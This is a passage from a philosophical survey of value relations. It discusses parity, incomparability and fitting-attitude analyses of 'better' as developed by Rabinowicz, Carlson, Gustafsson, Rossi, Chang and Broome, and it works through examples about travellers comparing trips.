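Gert promised to define every positive value relation in terms of "better", "worse" and "equally good". Rabinowicz shows that this is impossible for parity if value relations depend on permissible preferences. In the example of the travellers Ana, Ben and Cleo, Australia and South Africa are on a par if all three orderings are permissible and incomparable if only Cleo's is. Yet betterness is the same in both cases, and no two different trips are equally good in either. A definition of parity that used only the three traditional relations would therefore count Australia and South Africa as on a par in both cases or in neither, so it would be wrong in one of them.

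The point holds for any collection of items. Given any pattern of betterness and equal goodness that K could produce, one possible K contains all the complete orderings that respect the pattern, so every remaining pair is on a par. Another contains a single ordering, which ranks better items above worse ones, ties equally good ones, and has gaps everywhere else, so every remaining pair is incomparable. Both classes meet the two conditions.

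Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, nevertheless offers a definition of the kind that Gert promised. He does not assume that value relations depend on preferences, and his aim is to make Chang's idea more precise. Chang describes the difference in value between two items on a par as "nonzero" but "unbiased", like the distance between London and Glasgow, which is the same in both directions. Carlson finds the analogy flawed. One thing can be better or longer than another, but it cannot have more distance than another, since distance belongs to pairs. His own definition has two steps:

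- a is **almost better** than b if a is not better than b, but either everything better than a is also better than b, or everything worse than b is also worse than a.
- a and b are **on a par** if neither is better than the other, and some third item is either better than one of them and almost better than the other, or worse than one of them and almost worse than the other.

"Almost worse" is the converse of "almost better". Suppose we raise the bonus on the Australian trip in small steps. With $800 it is still not better than South Africa, but anything better than Australia with $800 is also better than South Africa. Australia with $800 is therefore almost better than South Africa. It is also better than Australia without the bonus, so the two trips without bonuses are on a par.

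To show that every case of parity fits the definition, Carlson makes four assumptions:

1. Items on a par are not related by "better", "worse" or "equally good".
2. Two items are not on a par if exactly the same things are better than each of them and exactly the same things are worse.
3. If two items are on a par, some item is better than everything that is better than just one of them, or some item is worse than everything that is worse than just one of them.
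4. There are only finitely many steps of betterness between a better item and a worse one.

Suppose that a and b are on a par, that c is better than everything that is better than just one of them, and that d is better than a but not better than b. If everything better than d is better than b, then d is almost better than b, and d is the third item that the definition needs. Otherwise, some item better than d is not better than b, and we can repeat the test on that item. Each item we reach is better than a and not better than b, so c is better than all of them. By assumption 4 this process has to end, and the last item is better than a and almost better than b. The other cases are similar. Where items form a continuum, Carlson sorts them into narrow bands and applies the argument to the bands.

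To show that everything that fits the definition is a case of parity, he needs two further assumptions:

5. Items that fit the definition are comparable.
6. Comparable items that are not related by "better", "worse" or "equally good" are on a par.

Carlson concedes that assumptions 5 and 6 are both debatable. He supports assumption 5 with a strengthened version of Chang's chaining argument. Assumption 6 is a claim of Chang's, and he notes that she gives little support for it.

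Rabinowicz describes two small domains on which the two definitions of parity give different results. The first contains only x and y, and neither is better than the other. With no third item, they are not on a par by Carlson's definition. But they are on a par in the model if K contains opposite preferences between them, as it may. The second domain contains x, y and z, and the only betterness relation is that z is better than x. Nothing is better than z, so it is trivially true that everything better than z is better than y. That makes z almost better than y, and since z is better than x, x and y are on a par by Carlson's definition. But if every ordering in K has a gap between x and y, they are incomparable in the model.

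Carlson's definition ranges over all possible bearers of some kind of value, so he could say that such tiny domains do not matter. This is a good answer to the two-item case, because a domain of all possible trips will include a slightly improved x that is better than x but not better than y, and x and y will then differ in how they relate to other items. It does not settle the other case, because a class with a single ordering makes every unranked pair incomparable, however large the domain, including pairs that fit Carlson's definition. He could exclude such a class only by using assumption 5, so the disagreement depends on whether the chaining argument is sound.

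### Fifteen basic relations

For any two items x and y, there are four possible attitudes: preferring x, being indifferent, preferring y, and having a gap. Each is either permissible or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Since K is not empty, at least one attitude must be permissible, which leaves fifteen. The numbering below follows Rabinowicz.

| Type | Prefer x | Indifferent | Prefer y | Gap | Relation of x to y |
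|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | | | | better |
| 2 | yes | yes | | | at least as good, but neither better nor equally good |
| 3 | | yes | | | equally good |
| 4 | | yes | yes | | at most as good, but neither worse nor equally good |
| 5 | | | yes | | worse |
| 6 | yes | | yes | | fully on a par |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | | fully on a par |
| 8 | yes | | yes | yes | on a par |
| 9 | yes | yes | yes | yes | on a par |
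| 10 | yes | | | yes | no standard name |
| 11 | yes | yes | | yes | no standard name |
| 12 | | yes | | yes | no standard name |
| 13 | | yes | yes | yes | no standard name |
| 14 | | | yes | yes | no standard name |
| 15 | | | | yes | incomparable |

Parity covers four of the basic relations, types 6 to 9, whereas "better", "worse", "equally good" and "incomparable" each cover one. The items are fully comparable in types 1 to 7 and at least weakly incomparable in types 8 to 15.

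Type 2 is strange because philosophers usually define "at least as good" as "better or equally good", and in type 2 an item is at least as good as another without being either. Suppose two trips are identical except that one includes a voucher for free drinks. A person may care about free drinks or not, but it would be a mistake to hold the voucher against the trip, since one can throw it away. One ought then either to prefer the trip with the voucher or to be indifferent, so it seems right to say that this trip is at least as good. But it is not better, because indifference is permissible, and the trips are not equally good, because it is also permissible to prefer the one with the voucher.

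In Rabinowicz's model, x is at least as good as y if every ordering in K either ranks x above y or ties them, which covers types 1, 2 and 3. He concludes that we have to give up the usual definition of "at least as good" as "better or equally good". We also can't define "better" as "at least as good, but not the other way round", because the trip with the voucher meets that description without being better.

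In such cases, two changes that each fail to make an option better can together make it better. Consider a plain trip, the same trip with a museum pass, and the same trip with both the pass and the drinks voucher. Suppose the only two permissible orderings are those of a traveller who cares about drinks but not museums and a traveller who cares about museums but not drinks. The trip with both extras is not better than the trip with the pass, because the traveller who cares about museums is indifferent between them. The trip with the pass is not better than the plain trip, because the traveller who cares about drinks is indifferent between those. But the trip with both extras is better than the plain trip, because both travellers prefer it.

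Chang's model with many utility functions would classify the two trips that differ only in the voucher as on a par, since neither is better and they are not equally good. Rabinowicz finds this implausible, because it is permissible to prefer the trip with the voucher but never permissible to prefer the trip without it.

Types 10 to 14 are even less familiar. In type 10, a person may prefer x or have no attitude, but it would be a mistake to prefer y or to be indifferent. Two careers could be related this way if the reasons favouring one are strong enough to justify preferring it but not to require it. The items are comparable in the sense that it is permissible to have some attitude, but they are not on a par and none of the three traditional relations holds between them. If any pair of type 2 or type 10 exists, Carlson's assumption 6 is false, and so is Chang's claim that parity and the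 three traditional relations are the only ways of being comparable.

K contains more information than the table, which considers only two items at a time. Monet, Cézanne and Mondrian might all be on a par with one another. But Rabinowicz suggests that, because Monet and Cézanne are so similar, anyone who prefers Monet to Mondrian might still be required to prefer Cézanne to Mondrian. K can represent this requirement by leaving out every ordering that violates it, while the table would classify the three pairs the same way with or without the requirement.

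A similar table for three items would be impractically long. Rabinowicz counts 28 ways in which one ordering can arrange three items, but there are 29: nineteen without ties, nine in which exactly two items are tied, and one in which all three are. There are therefore 2²⁹ − 1 possible combinations, more than 500 million.

### Further conditions on K

All fifteen types are logically possible, but some of them may never occur. Types 6 and 8 are doubtful, because in both it is permissible to prefer either item and yet a mistake to be indifferent. Rabinowicz considers a "convexity" condition that would exclude them:

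- If K contains an ordering that ranks x above y and another that ranks y above x, then K also contains one that ties them.

The condition is natural if opposite preferences come from different ways of weighting the same features. Ana gives beaches 70 per cent of the weight and Ben gives them 30 per cent. If both weightings are permissible, the weightings between them should be permissible too. At 50 per cent, Australia and South Africa get the same score. With the one-point bonus for Australia, they tie at 49.5 per cent.

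The three orderings of the artists do not satisfy the condition, because Mozart+ is above Michelangelo in two of them and below him in the other, but never tied with him. One could repair the example without changing any betterness relations by adding a fourth ordering, with Mozart+ and Michelangelo tied at the top and Mozart below them.

David Braddon-Mitchell suggested a counterexample to convexity that Rabinowicz finds plausible. A person who knows both analytic and continental philosophy may prefer either, but it seems irrational to be indifferent between them. In *Values Compared*, Rabinowicz adds that a gap in one's preferences might also be permissible here, which would make the pair an instance of type 8.

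The example is partly a joke, and one could reply that indifference between the two traditions is merely rare. But it does show that the convexity condition assumes a compromise between two reasonable weightings is also reasonable. The two traditions arguably disagree about what philosophy is for. If so, it might be reasonable to adopt either view of its purpose but not an average of the two. Convexity is more convincing for holidays, where one can easily care a little more or less about beaches.

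One might also require that a gap be permissible whenever two items are on a par. This would exclude types 6 and 7. Together with convexity, it would leave only type 9 as a form of parity, in which every attitude to the two items is permissible.

Conditions like these apply to K as a whole, whereas we can check transitivity one ordering at a time. Convexity, for example, requires K to contain certain orderings if it contains certain others. Rabinowicz thinks it is often difficult to decide whether such conditions hold in general, and he does not build them into the model.

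A third possible condition is that indirectly comparable items are never incomparable. Rabinowicz calls x and y indirectly comparable if, in every ordering in K, a chain of items leads from x to y with no gap between neighbours. *Sophie's Choice*, if it is a case of incomparability at all, seems to involve incomparable options that are connected in this way. Saving either child is better than saving neither, so every permissible ordering connects the two options through the option of saving neither, even if all of them leave a gap between saving one child and saving the other. Anyone who adopted this condition would have to deny that the mother's two options are incomparable.

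## What the analysis must mean by preference

The definitions from K use the notion of preference without defining it. They would be circular if preferring x to y meant judging x to be better than y, as one familiar view holds, because they would then explain "better" in terms of judgements about what is better. In 2008 Rabinowicz avoided this circularity by following Gert and treating preferences as dispositions to choose. He later found four problems with this reading and replaced it.

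### Preference as a disposition to choose

On the first reading, preferring x to y means being disposed to choose x when one has to choose between them, and being indifferent means being equally prepared to choose either. Someone with a preferential gap has neither disposition. She will still choose if she has to, but not because she was disposed to choose that way.

Preference gaps and indifference can lead to the same choice, so Rabinowicz distinguishes them by how the person makes it. An indifferent person simply takes one of the two options, whereas a person with a gap chooses without having resolved the conflict between her reasons.

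A series of trades can be indirect evidence of a gap. Suppose Cleo swaps the Australian trip with the $100 bonus for the South African trip, and then swaps that for the Australian trip without the bonus. She now has a trip she likes less than the one she started with. Her trades would make sense if she had no disposition to choose between South Africa and either Australian trip, and did not foresee the second trade when she made the first. But she might also have changed her mind between the trades, or her preferences might have been cyclic all along.

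John Broome objected that whatever a person does, something in her must have disposed her to do it. Every choice would then reveal a preference or indifference, and there would be no gaps in her preferences. Rabinowicz replied by narrowing the definition of a preference to a disposition to make a deliberate choice based on balancing the reasons. Someone who picks a trip without balancing them therefore does not reveal a preference. The narrower definition has some independent support, since Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen had already argued in 2004 that the attitudes in a fitting-attitude analysis should be based on reasons.

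### Four problems

Rabinowicz begins with the weakness he had already conceded. In the model, the transitivity of betterness depends on a norm for preferences and not on the meaning of "better". On the choice reading, it is easy to see how someone could violate this norm. A person can be disposed, perhaps irrationally, to choose Australia over South Africa, South Africa over Peru, and Peru over Australia.

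The norm that preferences should be transitive is also open to dispute. The weight someone gives to a feature may change with the options on offer, so even a circle of reasoned choices might be defensible. Betterness is supposed to be transitive without exception, and Donald Davidson's claim that we could not make sense of a person as having attitudes at all unless she were largely rational is too weak to support this. His claim may be a conceptual truth, but it allows occasional violations.

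A second difficulty explains why clear examples of incomparability are hard to find. On the choice reading, two things are incomparable only if it would be a mistake to weigh the reasons and reach a conclusion. That may be true of the mother's options in *Sophie's Choice*.

But a requirement not to weigh one's children against each other seems to be moral, and Rabinowicz thinks moral requirements do not belong in the analysis. Morality might require us to love our neighbours even if they are not lovable. If such requirements counted, the analysis would imply that these neighbours were lovable. So the best example of a required gap on the choice reading is probably not an example of incomparability in value.

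Examples of incomparability are easier to find when the standard of comparison does not apply to one of the items. Mozart was not a sculptor, so one might say that he is incomparable with everyone else in excellence as a sculptor. Rabinowicz calls such cases essential incomparability. But they give no reason to think that two sculptors, or two children, could be incomparable.

Andrew Reisner and Sarah Stroud raised the third problem, which concerns people who know that two things are on a par. Suppose that Ben prefers South Africa to Australia and then comes to believe that the trips are on a par. He now thinks that it is permissible to prefer South Africa but that South Africa is not better. On the choice reading, his preference is a disposition to choose South Africa because the reasons for it are stronger. It is hard to see how he could think that they are stronger and also deny that South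 Africa is better. If he cannot do both, he cannot go on preferring South Africa, and the opposite preferences that make the trips on a par are available only to people who do not realise that the trips are on a par.

Finally, we compare many things that nobody can choose, such as Mozart and Haydn as composers. We can choose to listen to Mozart's music, or to vote for him in a contest for the greatest composer of the eighteenth century, but preferences about these acts can differ from preferences about the composers. Someone who has heard too much Mozart lately may choose to listen to Haydn without thinking any less of Mozart.

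### Favouring one thing more than another

In 2011 Rabinowicz proposed a new account of preference, which he also defended in his 2012 article. On this account, a preference is a difference in degree between two attitudes, each directed at a single item. To prefer x to y is to favour x more than one favours y. Similarly, a person can be more afraid of dogs than of spiders without ever having thought about the two together. The choice reading, by contrast, treats a preference as one attitude directed at two items.

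Favouring includes attitudes such as liking, desiring and admiring. A person is indifferent between two items if she favours them to the same degree. She has a preferential gap if the degrees are incommensurable, meaning that they are not equal and neither is greater. This can happen when the attitudes are of different kinds, such as liking and admiring, but also when they are of the same broad kind. In Rabinowicz's example, we may admire both Isaac Newton and Mother Teresa, but in such different ways that it would be hopeless to ask whom we admire more.

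The construction of K now has an extra stage:

1. Let D be a set of possible degrees of favouring, ordered by the relation "greater than". This relation is transitive and asymmetric, but it may leave some pairs of degrees unranked.
2. An assignment f gives each item x a degree f(x) from D. It represents how strongly one person might favour all the items.
3. In f, x is weakly preferred to y if and only if f(x) is greater than f(y) or the same as f(y).
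4. F is the class of all permissible assignments.
5. K is the class of all the orderings that the assignments in F produce.

The value relations then follow from K as before. The two rows of numbers for Ana and Ben are simple examples of assignments. If both are in F, Australia and South Africa are on a par.

Numbers will not do for Newton and Mother Teresa, because any two numbers are ranked. Suppose instead that there are three degrees of admiration for intellect, i1, i2 and i3, and two degrees of admiration for goodness, g1 and g2. A higher number means a greater degree of the same kind of admiration, but no degree of one kind is greater than or equal to a degree of the other. Let "lesser Newton" be an imaginary Newton who made one discovery fewer, and suppose that only two assignments are permissible:

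| | Newton | Lesser Newton | Mother Teresa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment | i3 | i2 | g1 |
| Second assignment | i2 | i1 | g2 |

Newton gets a greater degree than lesser Newton in both assignments, so he is more worthy of admiration. Both assignments leave a gap between Mother Teresa and each of the Newtons, so she is incomparable with them. The first assignment gives lesser Newton the same degree that the second gives Newton. This would have been a problem for Gert's ranges, but it isn't one here because we never compare degrees across assignments.

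The example also shows that F contains more information than K. The two assignments produce the same ordering, so K has only one member. Since value relations depend only on the orderings, the extra information does not affect them. Rabinowicz suggests that anyone who finds it excessive can treat assignments that produce the same ordering as interchangeable.

### The four problems again

Every assignment produces a reflexive and transitive ordering. It is reflexive because f(x) is the same as itself. For transitivity, suppose that x is weakly preferred to y and y to z. If f(x) is the same as f(y) and f(y) is the same as f(z), then f(x) is the same as f(z). If at least one of the steps is from a greater degree to a lesser one, f(x) is greater than f(z). So transitivity follows from the meaning of "greater" and is no longer a norm that a person's preferences might violate.

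Broome has argued that all comparatives are transitive, because "longer" means "more long", "heavier" means "more heavy", and so on. Rabinowicz is not fully convinced, because of an example from Johan Brännmark about times of day. Nine in the morning is later than three in the morning, three in the afternoon is later than that, and nine in the evening is later still, but three in the morning is later than nine in the evening. Even if some comparatives can be cyclic, Rabinowicz finds it very plausible that "greater" and "better" cannot.

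On this solution, a traveller who chooses Australia over South Africa, South Africa over Peru and Peru over Australia can no longer have preferences that match all three choices. Either the degrees to which she favours the trips changed along the way, or some of her choices did not follow her preferences. This plausibly describes many real cases. The solution is less welcome to philosophers such as Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, who argue that betterness itself is not transitive, because the analysis, if correct, makes their view a contradiction.

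Required gaps are also easier to find, since they don't depend on a moral dilemma. Newton and Mother Teresa both deserve admiration, but if they deserve very different kinds of admiration, the degrees may be incommensurable in every permissible assignment. Rabinowicz adds that different attitudes need not be incommensurable, since we plausibly favour something we greatly admire more than something we like only a little.

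This approach may, however, find too much incomparability. Admiring a composer arguably differs from admiring a sculptor as much as admiring a physicist differs from admiring a nun. If that difference requires a gap between Newton and Mother Teresa, it may also require one between Mozart and Michelangelo, who are the standard example of parity. To keep the artists on a par, one would have to explain why some permissible assignments rank our admiration for them when none ranks our admiration for the scientist and the saint. It would be circular to answer that only the artists are comparable in value, because the degrees are supposed to explain comparability in value.

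The new account avoids the fourth problem, because one can admire Mozart more than Haydn even though one cannot choose him over Haydn. It also covers more specific comparisons. If the assignments contain only degrees of admiration, the resulting relation is "more admirable", and if they contain only degrees of desire, it is "more desirable". But the new account connects value to choice less closely. On the first reading, someone who ought to prefer the better trip ought to be disposed to choose it. On the second, she ought to favour it more, and we need a further principle to conclude that she ought to choose what she favours more.

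### Preferring one of two things on a par

Rabinowicz has two replies to the third problem. One keeps the choice reading and appeals to how people weight different features. Ben gives wildlife 70 per cent of the weight, and the reasons for South Africa are stronger on that weighting. But he can recognise that his weighting is optional and that Ana's is just as good, so he can see the reasons as favouring South Africa and still deny that it is better.

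The other reply uses the new account, on which Ben's preference consists of two separate attitudes. He favours Australia to some degree, and he favours South Africa to a greater degree. He can have both attitudes without comparing the trips, and they do not even appear to conflict with his belief that neither trip is better.

*The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations and the Preferences vs. Value Judgements* (Rossi 2017) argues that Rabinowicz's replies do not succeed. The objection assumes that a strict preference involves judging one thing better, and both replies may leave this assumption in place. Once Ben admits that his weighting is optional, he seems entitled only to the claim that the reasons for South Africa are stronger given that weighting. It is unclear why this should settle what he prefers all things considered. As for the second reply, Ben can notice that he favours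 South Africa more and ask whether it deserves to be favoured more. If he thinks it does, he seems to judge that it is better. If he thinks it does not, he has a preference that he does not regard as a response to the merits of the trips.

The last point may be less damaging than it looks. Ben can prefer South Africa without thinking that it deserves more favour than Australia, as long as the degrees to which he favours the two trips are jointly permissible. People often regard their tastes this way, and few feel pressure to give up a favourite composer on learning that other favourites are equally reasonable. The objection is harder to answer for preferences that are supposed to result from weighing reasons, which are the ones that matter in the analysis.

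Rossi proposes to keep opposite preferences in the definition of parity but to weaken the sense in which they are permissible. When two things are on a par, each preference is only relatively permissible. He defends this by distinguishing sufficient reasons from decisive ones. Roughly, a sufficient reason is strong enough to justify a preference, and a decisive reason is strong enough to require it. The same distinction leads him to classify value relations into more types than Rabinowicz's fifteen basic ones.

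A qualification of this kind could help in the case of the travellers. Suppose that preferring South Africa is permissible relative to a weighting that favours wildlife. Ben can then judge that South Africa is better relative to that weighting, even if it is not better without qualification. But someone who takes this approach has to explain why Ben's being permitted to adopt the weighting doesn't make the corresponding preference permissible without qualification. Otherwise the original objection will return.

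### A special preference for things on a par

Both of Rabinowicz's accounts of preference allow only four attitudes to a pair of items: preferring the first, preferring the second, being indifferent and having a gap. None of these corresponds specifically to parity. Johan Gustafsson argued in 2013 that this is a mistake. According to his principle of value-preference symmetry, every value relation has a corresponding preference relation, and vice versa. "Better" corresponds to preference and "equally good" to indifference, so parity should correspond to an attitude that he calls preferential parity. On this view, two things are on a par if one is required to hold them preferentially on a par.

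If Gustafsson is right, parity gives us no reason to use a set of orderings. A single required ordering would be enough if it could mark some pairs as preferentially on a par. His definitions of the other relations are the same as Rabinowicz's and use only required preference, so his theory is also simpler.

Rossi rejects both of Gustafsson's arguments in *Sur la symétrie présumée entre valeurs et préférences* (2014), and revises and extends the criticism in *Value and Preference Relations* (2015).

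Gustafsson's first argument is that every argument for or against additional value relations works equally well for preferences. The small-improvement argument and the chaining argument are supposed to show that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. One can restate both arguments in terms of preferences, and Ronald de Sousa's 1974 version of the small-improvement argument was already about attitudes. Gustafsson therefore asks why the arguments would establish a fourth value relation but not a new preference relation.

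Rossi points out that the restatement is unsurprising. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz agree that "better" means "ought to be preferred", so any argument about what is better is also an argument about required preferences. Restated this way, the two arguments conclude that sometimes neither a preference, nor indifference, nor a gap is required. But this is already true of the two trips in Rabinowicz's model, because opposite preferences are both permissible. We would need a further attitude only if one attitude had to be required in each case, which Rabinowicz denies.

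Rabinowicz suggested a different restatement to Rossi, in terms of permissible preferences. Suppose that for some pairs of items it is impermissible to prefer either item or to be indifferent, yet permissible not to have a gap. There would then have to be some other attitude, and Gustafsson's view would have the advantage. But Rossi finds the claim that it is impermissible to prefer either item much less plausible than the premises of the original argument. For the trips, this claim would mean that anyone who preferred Australia or South Africa was making a mistake, and the judgement that neither trip is better does not support that.

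The restated chaining argument has a weakness too. It depends on the principle that a slight change in one respect never turns a pair on which some attitude is required into one on which a gap is required. Rossi notes that a slight change might instead make a gap permissible without requiring it. That suggests the weaker principle that if two things are fully comparable, a slight change in one leaves them at least weakly comparable, meaning that a gap is not required. But this principle supports only one step of the chain, because after that step the items may no longer be fully comparable.

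A more basic problem is that Gustafsson does not explain what preferential parity is. He holds that a fitting-attitude analysis does not have to explain the preference relations it uses. Rossi replies that this would be acceptable if we had independent reasons to believe in the symmetry between values and preferences, but that symmetry is the point in dispute. He considers several ways to fill the gap:

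- **A value judgement.** Holding two things preferentially on a par could be judging them to be on a par in value. This would make the symmetry principle obviously true, but parity would then appear in its own definition. Some philosophers offer fitting-attitude theories only to clarify value, without reducing it to something else, and they might not mind. Rabinowicz's account is supposed to be a reduction.
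- **Degrees on a par.** On the account of preference as a difference in degree, a person would have to favour two things to degrees that are themselves on a par. One could adapt Chang's description of parity and say that the difference between such degrees is nonzero but favours neither side. Carlson's criticism of that description carries over. Either the idea of a difference that favours one side comes back in, or preferential parity turns out to be just a gap.
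- **One preference or the other.** A person could hold two things on a par by either favouring the first more or favouring the second more. But then preferential parity would be nothing over and above ordinary preferences, whereas Gustafsson wants his analysis to stay neutral about whether parity reduces to the traditional relations. It would also conflict with another of his principles, that when none of a group of value relations holds between two things, one is not required to have any of the corresponding preferences.

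A defender of Gustafsson could reply that "incommensurable degrees" is no clearer than "degrees on a par". But Rabinowicz defines incommensurable degrees purely negatively, as degrees that differ although neither is greater. Preferential parity is supposed to be a positive attitude, distinct from a gap, so a negative description is not enough to define it.

Gustafsson's second argument is meant to show that his theory allows permissible disagreement. Like Rabinowicz, he accepts that when two things are on a par, it may be permissible to prefer either. This seems to conflict with his analysis, on which everyone ought to have the same attitude. He responds that the required attitude is a weak kind of preferential parity, which a person can have together with an ordinary preference. Ana and Ben would both hold the trips weakly on a par, as they ought to, but Ana would also prefer Australia and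 Ben South Africa.

Rossi objects that this seems ad hoc. The ordinary preference relations exclude one another, so nobody can prefer x to y and also be indifferent between them, and Rossi asks why the new relation should be different. Gustafsson describes weak parity as a pretheoretical notion that covers cases in which, for example, one thing is slightly better than another but not strictly better. Rossi thinks this is either incoherent or a description of yet another relation, approximate equality. If it is approximate equality, the symmetry principle would call for approximate indifference, and it would not follow that a person may also prefer one of the things.

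Rossi then argues that the solution undermines the principle it was meant to protect. Suppose Ana holds the trips weakly on a par and also prefers Australia. We can treat this combination as a single preference relation. The symmetry principle then requires a corresponding value relation, which would have to combine weak parity with "better". But in the cases at issue, neither trip is better. So Gustafsson has to give up either the symmetry principle or the claim that different preferences are permissible.

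The dilemma is convincing as long as weak parity in value excludes the traditional relations. Gustafsson could try to avoid it by letting two things be weakly on a par even when one is better than the other, which would give Ana's combination of attitudes a counterpart. But that does not help with the trips, where Ana and Ben may have opposite preferences and neither trip is better.

### Chang's refusal

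Chang thinks that both sides of this dispute start in the wrong place. Her view, which she calls "anti-buck-passing", implies that even a perfect match between parity and permissible preferences would not tell us what parity is. She makes the point with colours. Something is red if and only if it has a colour that is not blue, green, orange or any of the others, but being red does not consist in not being any of the other colours. In the same way, opposite preferences might be permissible whenever two things are on a par, even if parity consisted in something else.

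Chang also objects more specifically to Gert's definition of "better", on which it is a mistake not to choose the better of two things. Some philosophers defend satisficing, the view that it is sometimes no mistake to choose an option that is good enough when a better one is available. On Gert's definition, someone who says "this is better, but it is no mistake to choose the other" contradicts himself. Chang is unsympathetic to satisficing, but she doubts that a definition can refute it.

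Rabinowicz discusses an example from Michael Slote, a defender of satisficing. A poor family comes to a hotel looking for shelter. The manager gives them an ordinary room, which he considers good enough, although he thinks the presidential suite is better. Rabinowicz replies that the manager is using two standards of comparison. The suite is better as accommodation, and he ought to prefer it as accommodation, but for providing shelter the ordinary room is at least as good as the suite or on a par with it. In other cases, a satisficer may only mean that an option can be best even though its outcome is not. This is consistent with the analysis, provided we distinguish comparing options from comparing outcomes.

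This may be a good diagnosis of the examples, but it does not show that satisficers contradict themselves, and that was Chang's complaint. The account of preference as a difference in degree offers a better answer. If the suite is better, the manager ought to favour it more, but satisficers and their opponents can disagree without contradiction about whether he also ought to choose it. Only someone who thought it permissible to favour the worse option more, or both equally, would still contradict the definition.

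Chang's general point still holds. The meaning of "better" does not by itself imply any connection between value and rational response. Many defenders of the analysis could agree with her about meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many now offer it as a metaphysical account of value, not just a claim about words or concepts. But they think the trip with the bonus is better because one ought to prefer it, and Chang thinks this has yet to be shown.

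### Must everyone prefer the same things?

The notion of a permissible preference is well suited to answering another objection to fitting-attitude theories. If betterness is a matter of what one ought to prefer, and the "ought" applies to everyone, then everyone ought to have the same preferences, so whenever two people disagree, at least one of them is mistaken. That is hard to believe about holidays, careers, or which of two good causes to support.

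Gaps alone do not solve the problem. If K contained only Cleo's ordering, nobody would have to prefer Australia to South Africa or the reverse, but everyone would have to share her gap, so both Ana and Ben would be mistaken. People may differ only if K contains more than one ordering, and the more varied the orderings, the more they may differ.

Even so, the orderings in K all agree about any two things that are equally good, and about any two where one is better. Suppose two children have auditioned for the lead in a school play, and it would be equally good for either to get it. Every ordering in K then ties the two outcomes, so it is a mistake for the mother of one of them to prefer that her own daughter get the part. If it would be slightly better for the other child to get it, she ought to prefer that. Most people would think a mother may hope for her daughter's success in both cases.

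Parents would hope for their own children's success even if the children were alike in every relevant respect, and it is then hard to deny that the outcomes are equally good. So it is hard to maintain that the outcomes are on a par just because each mother may prefer her own child's success. The analysis could instead give each person a separate class K, so that each mother's orderings may favour her own child. But betterness would then vary from person to person, and we could no longer say that one outcome was simply better than the other.

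A different reply compares preferring with seeing. A nearby tree looks larger than an equally tall tree in the distance, and neither appearance is a mistake. Perhaps our preferences similarly give more weight to the success of those close to us, without our believing that it is better. This is attractive, but it treats a preference as an appearance that something is better. An analysis that explained "better" through such appearances would again rely on the notion it was supposed to explain.

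The assumption that the two mothers have opposite preferences about the same things may also be wrong. Rabinowicz mentions David Lewis's view that the objects of our preferences are properties of ourselves, not states of the world. Each mother wants to be someone whose child gets the part, so in a sense they both want the same thing, although only one of them can have it. If K ranked such properties, both mothers' preferences could be permissible, and even required. But the items in K would then be ways of being situated in the world, and we would need a further step to conclude that one outcome of the audition was better than the other.

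## Permissible disagreement compared with vagueness

The orderings in a set can also be read as precisifications, admissible ways of making "better" exact, instead of as preferences. Someone who thinks the small-improvement argument shows only that "better" is vague can read them this way and use the same mathematics. The two readings give the same result for every pair that all the orderings rank the same way, and conflicting results for all other pairs.

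### Two readings of the same set

Rabinowicz and his main opponent on this question, John Broome, both use a theory of vagueness called supervaluationism. On this theory, a sentence is true if it is true on every precisification (way of making its vague words precise) and false if it is false on every one. If it is true on some and false on others, it is indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false. For example, it is indeterminate whether a man of 181 centimetres is tall if we could reasonably draw the line at either 180 or 182.

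Suppose a set contains only the orderings of Ana, who ranks Australia above South Africa, and Ben, who does the opposite.

| Claim | Orderings as precisifications of "better" | Orderings as permissible preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Australia with the bonus is better than Australia without it | true | true |
| Australia is better than South Africa | neither true nor false | false |
| South Africa is better than Australia | neither true nor false | false |
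| One of the two countries is the better trip | true | false |
| Neither is better, and they are not equally good | false | true |

The fourth row follows from the theory of vagueness. On each precisification, one trip is better than the other, so it is true that one is better, although there is no answer as to which one. If the case is instead read as permissible disagreement, the trips are on a par, so neither is better.

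Suppose a traveller must book one of the trips, and ought to book the better one if either is better. If the trips are on a par, neither booking is a mistake. If "better" is vague, booking one of the two trips, Australia or South Africa, would be a mistake, but it is indeterminate which. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson still recommends choosing arbitrarily, because the traveller has no determinate reason to choose one trip over the other. Most philosophers who write about choice under vagueness also allow this. So in a single choice, the traveller may act the same way on either reading.

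If "better" means "ought to be preferred", the precisification reading implies that either Ana or Ben has a preference they ought not to have, though there is no fact about which one does. If both preferences are permissible, however, neither traveller is mistaken.

### The collapsing principle

In 1997 Broome argued that the two phenomena cannot exist side by side, because vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. His argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle:

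- If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y.

Broome meant the principle to hold for all comparatives, including "heavier" and "redder". Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, quotes his main illustration. Canberra names its suburbs after great Australians, and each new suburb has to go to the greatest Australian still without one. Suppose it is false that Wye is a greater Australian than Exe, but not false that Exe is greater than Wye. Broome thinks the suburb should plainly go to Exe, and that this could not be plain unless Exe were the greater Australian.

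However, there is another explanation for why the city should choose Exe. If the suburb goes to Exe, the city certainly does not pass over someone greater, whereas if it goes to Wye, it may be indeterminate whether the city has passed over someone greater. That is enough reason to choose Exe, even if it is indeterminate whether he is greater than Wye.

Broome applied the principle to population ethics in his 2004 book *Weighing Lives*. Many people think that adding a person to the world often makes it neither better nor worse, and that this neutrality holds across a range of levels of well-being. A miserable extra life would make the world worse, and perhaps a superbly happy one would make it better.

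As with the trips, the neutral additions must be incommensurable with the original world, not equally good. If levels 30 and 40 are both in the neutral range, a world with an extra person at 40 is better than one with the same person at 30, so the two cannot both be exactly as good as the world without that person.

The upper end of the range is presumably vague. Suppose that level 40 is clearly within it and that level 60 is a borderline case. Let A be the original world, B the world with an extra person at 40, and C the world with the same person at 60. As Rabinowicz reconstructs it, Broome's argument runs as follows:

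1. It is indeterminate whether C is better than A, because 60 is a borderline level.
2. B is determinately incommensurable with A, so it is false that A is better than B.
3. C is better than B, because the extra person is better off and everyone else is equally well off.
4. It is therefore false that A is better than C. If it were, then by transitivity A would also be better than B.
5. By the collapsing principle, it follows from steps 1 and 4 that C is better than A. This contradicts step 1.

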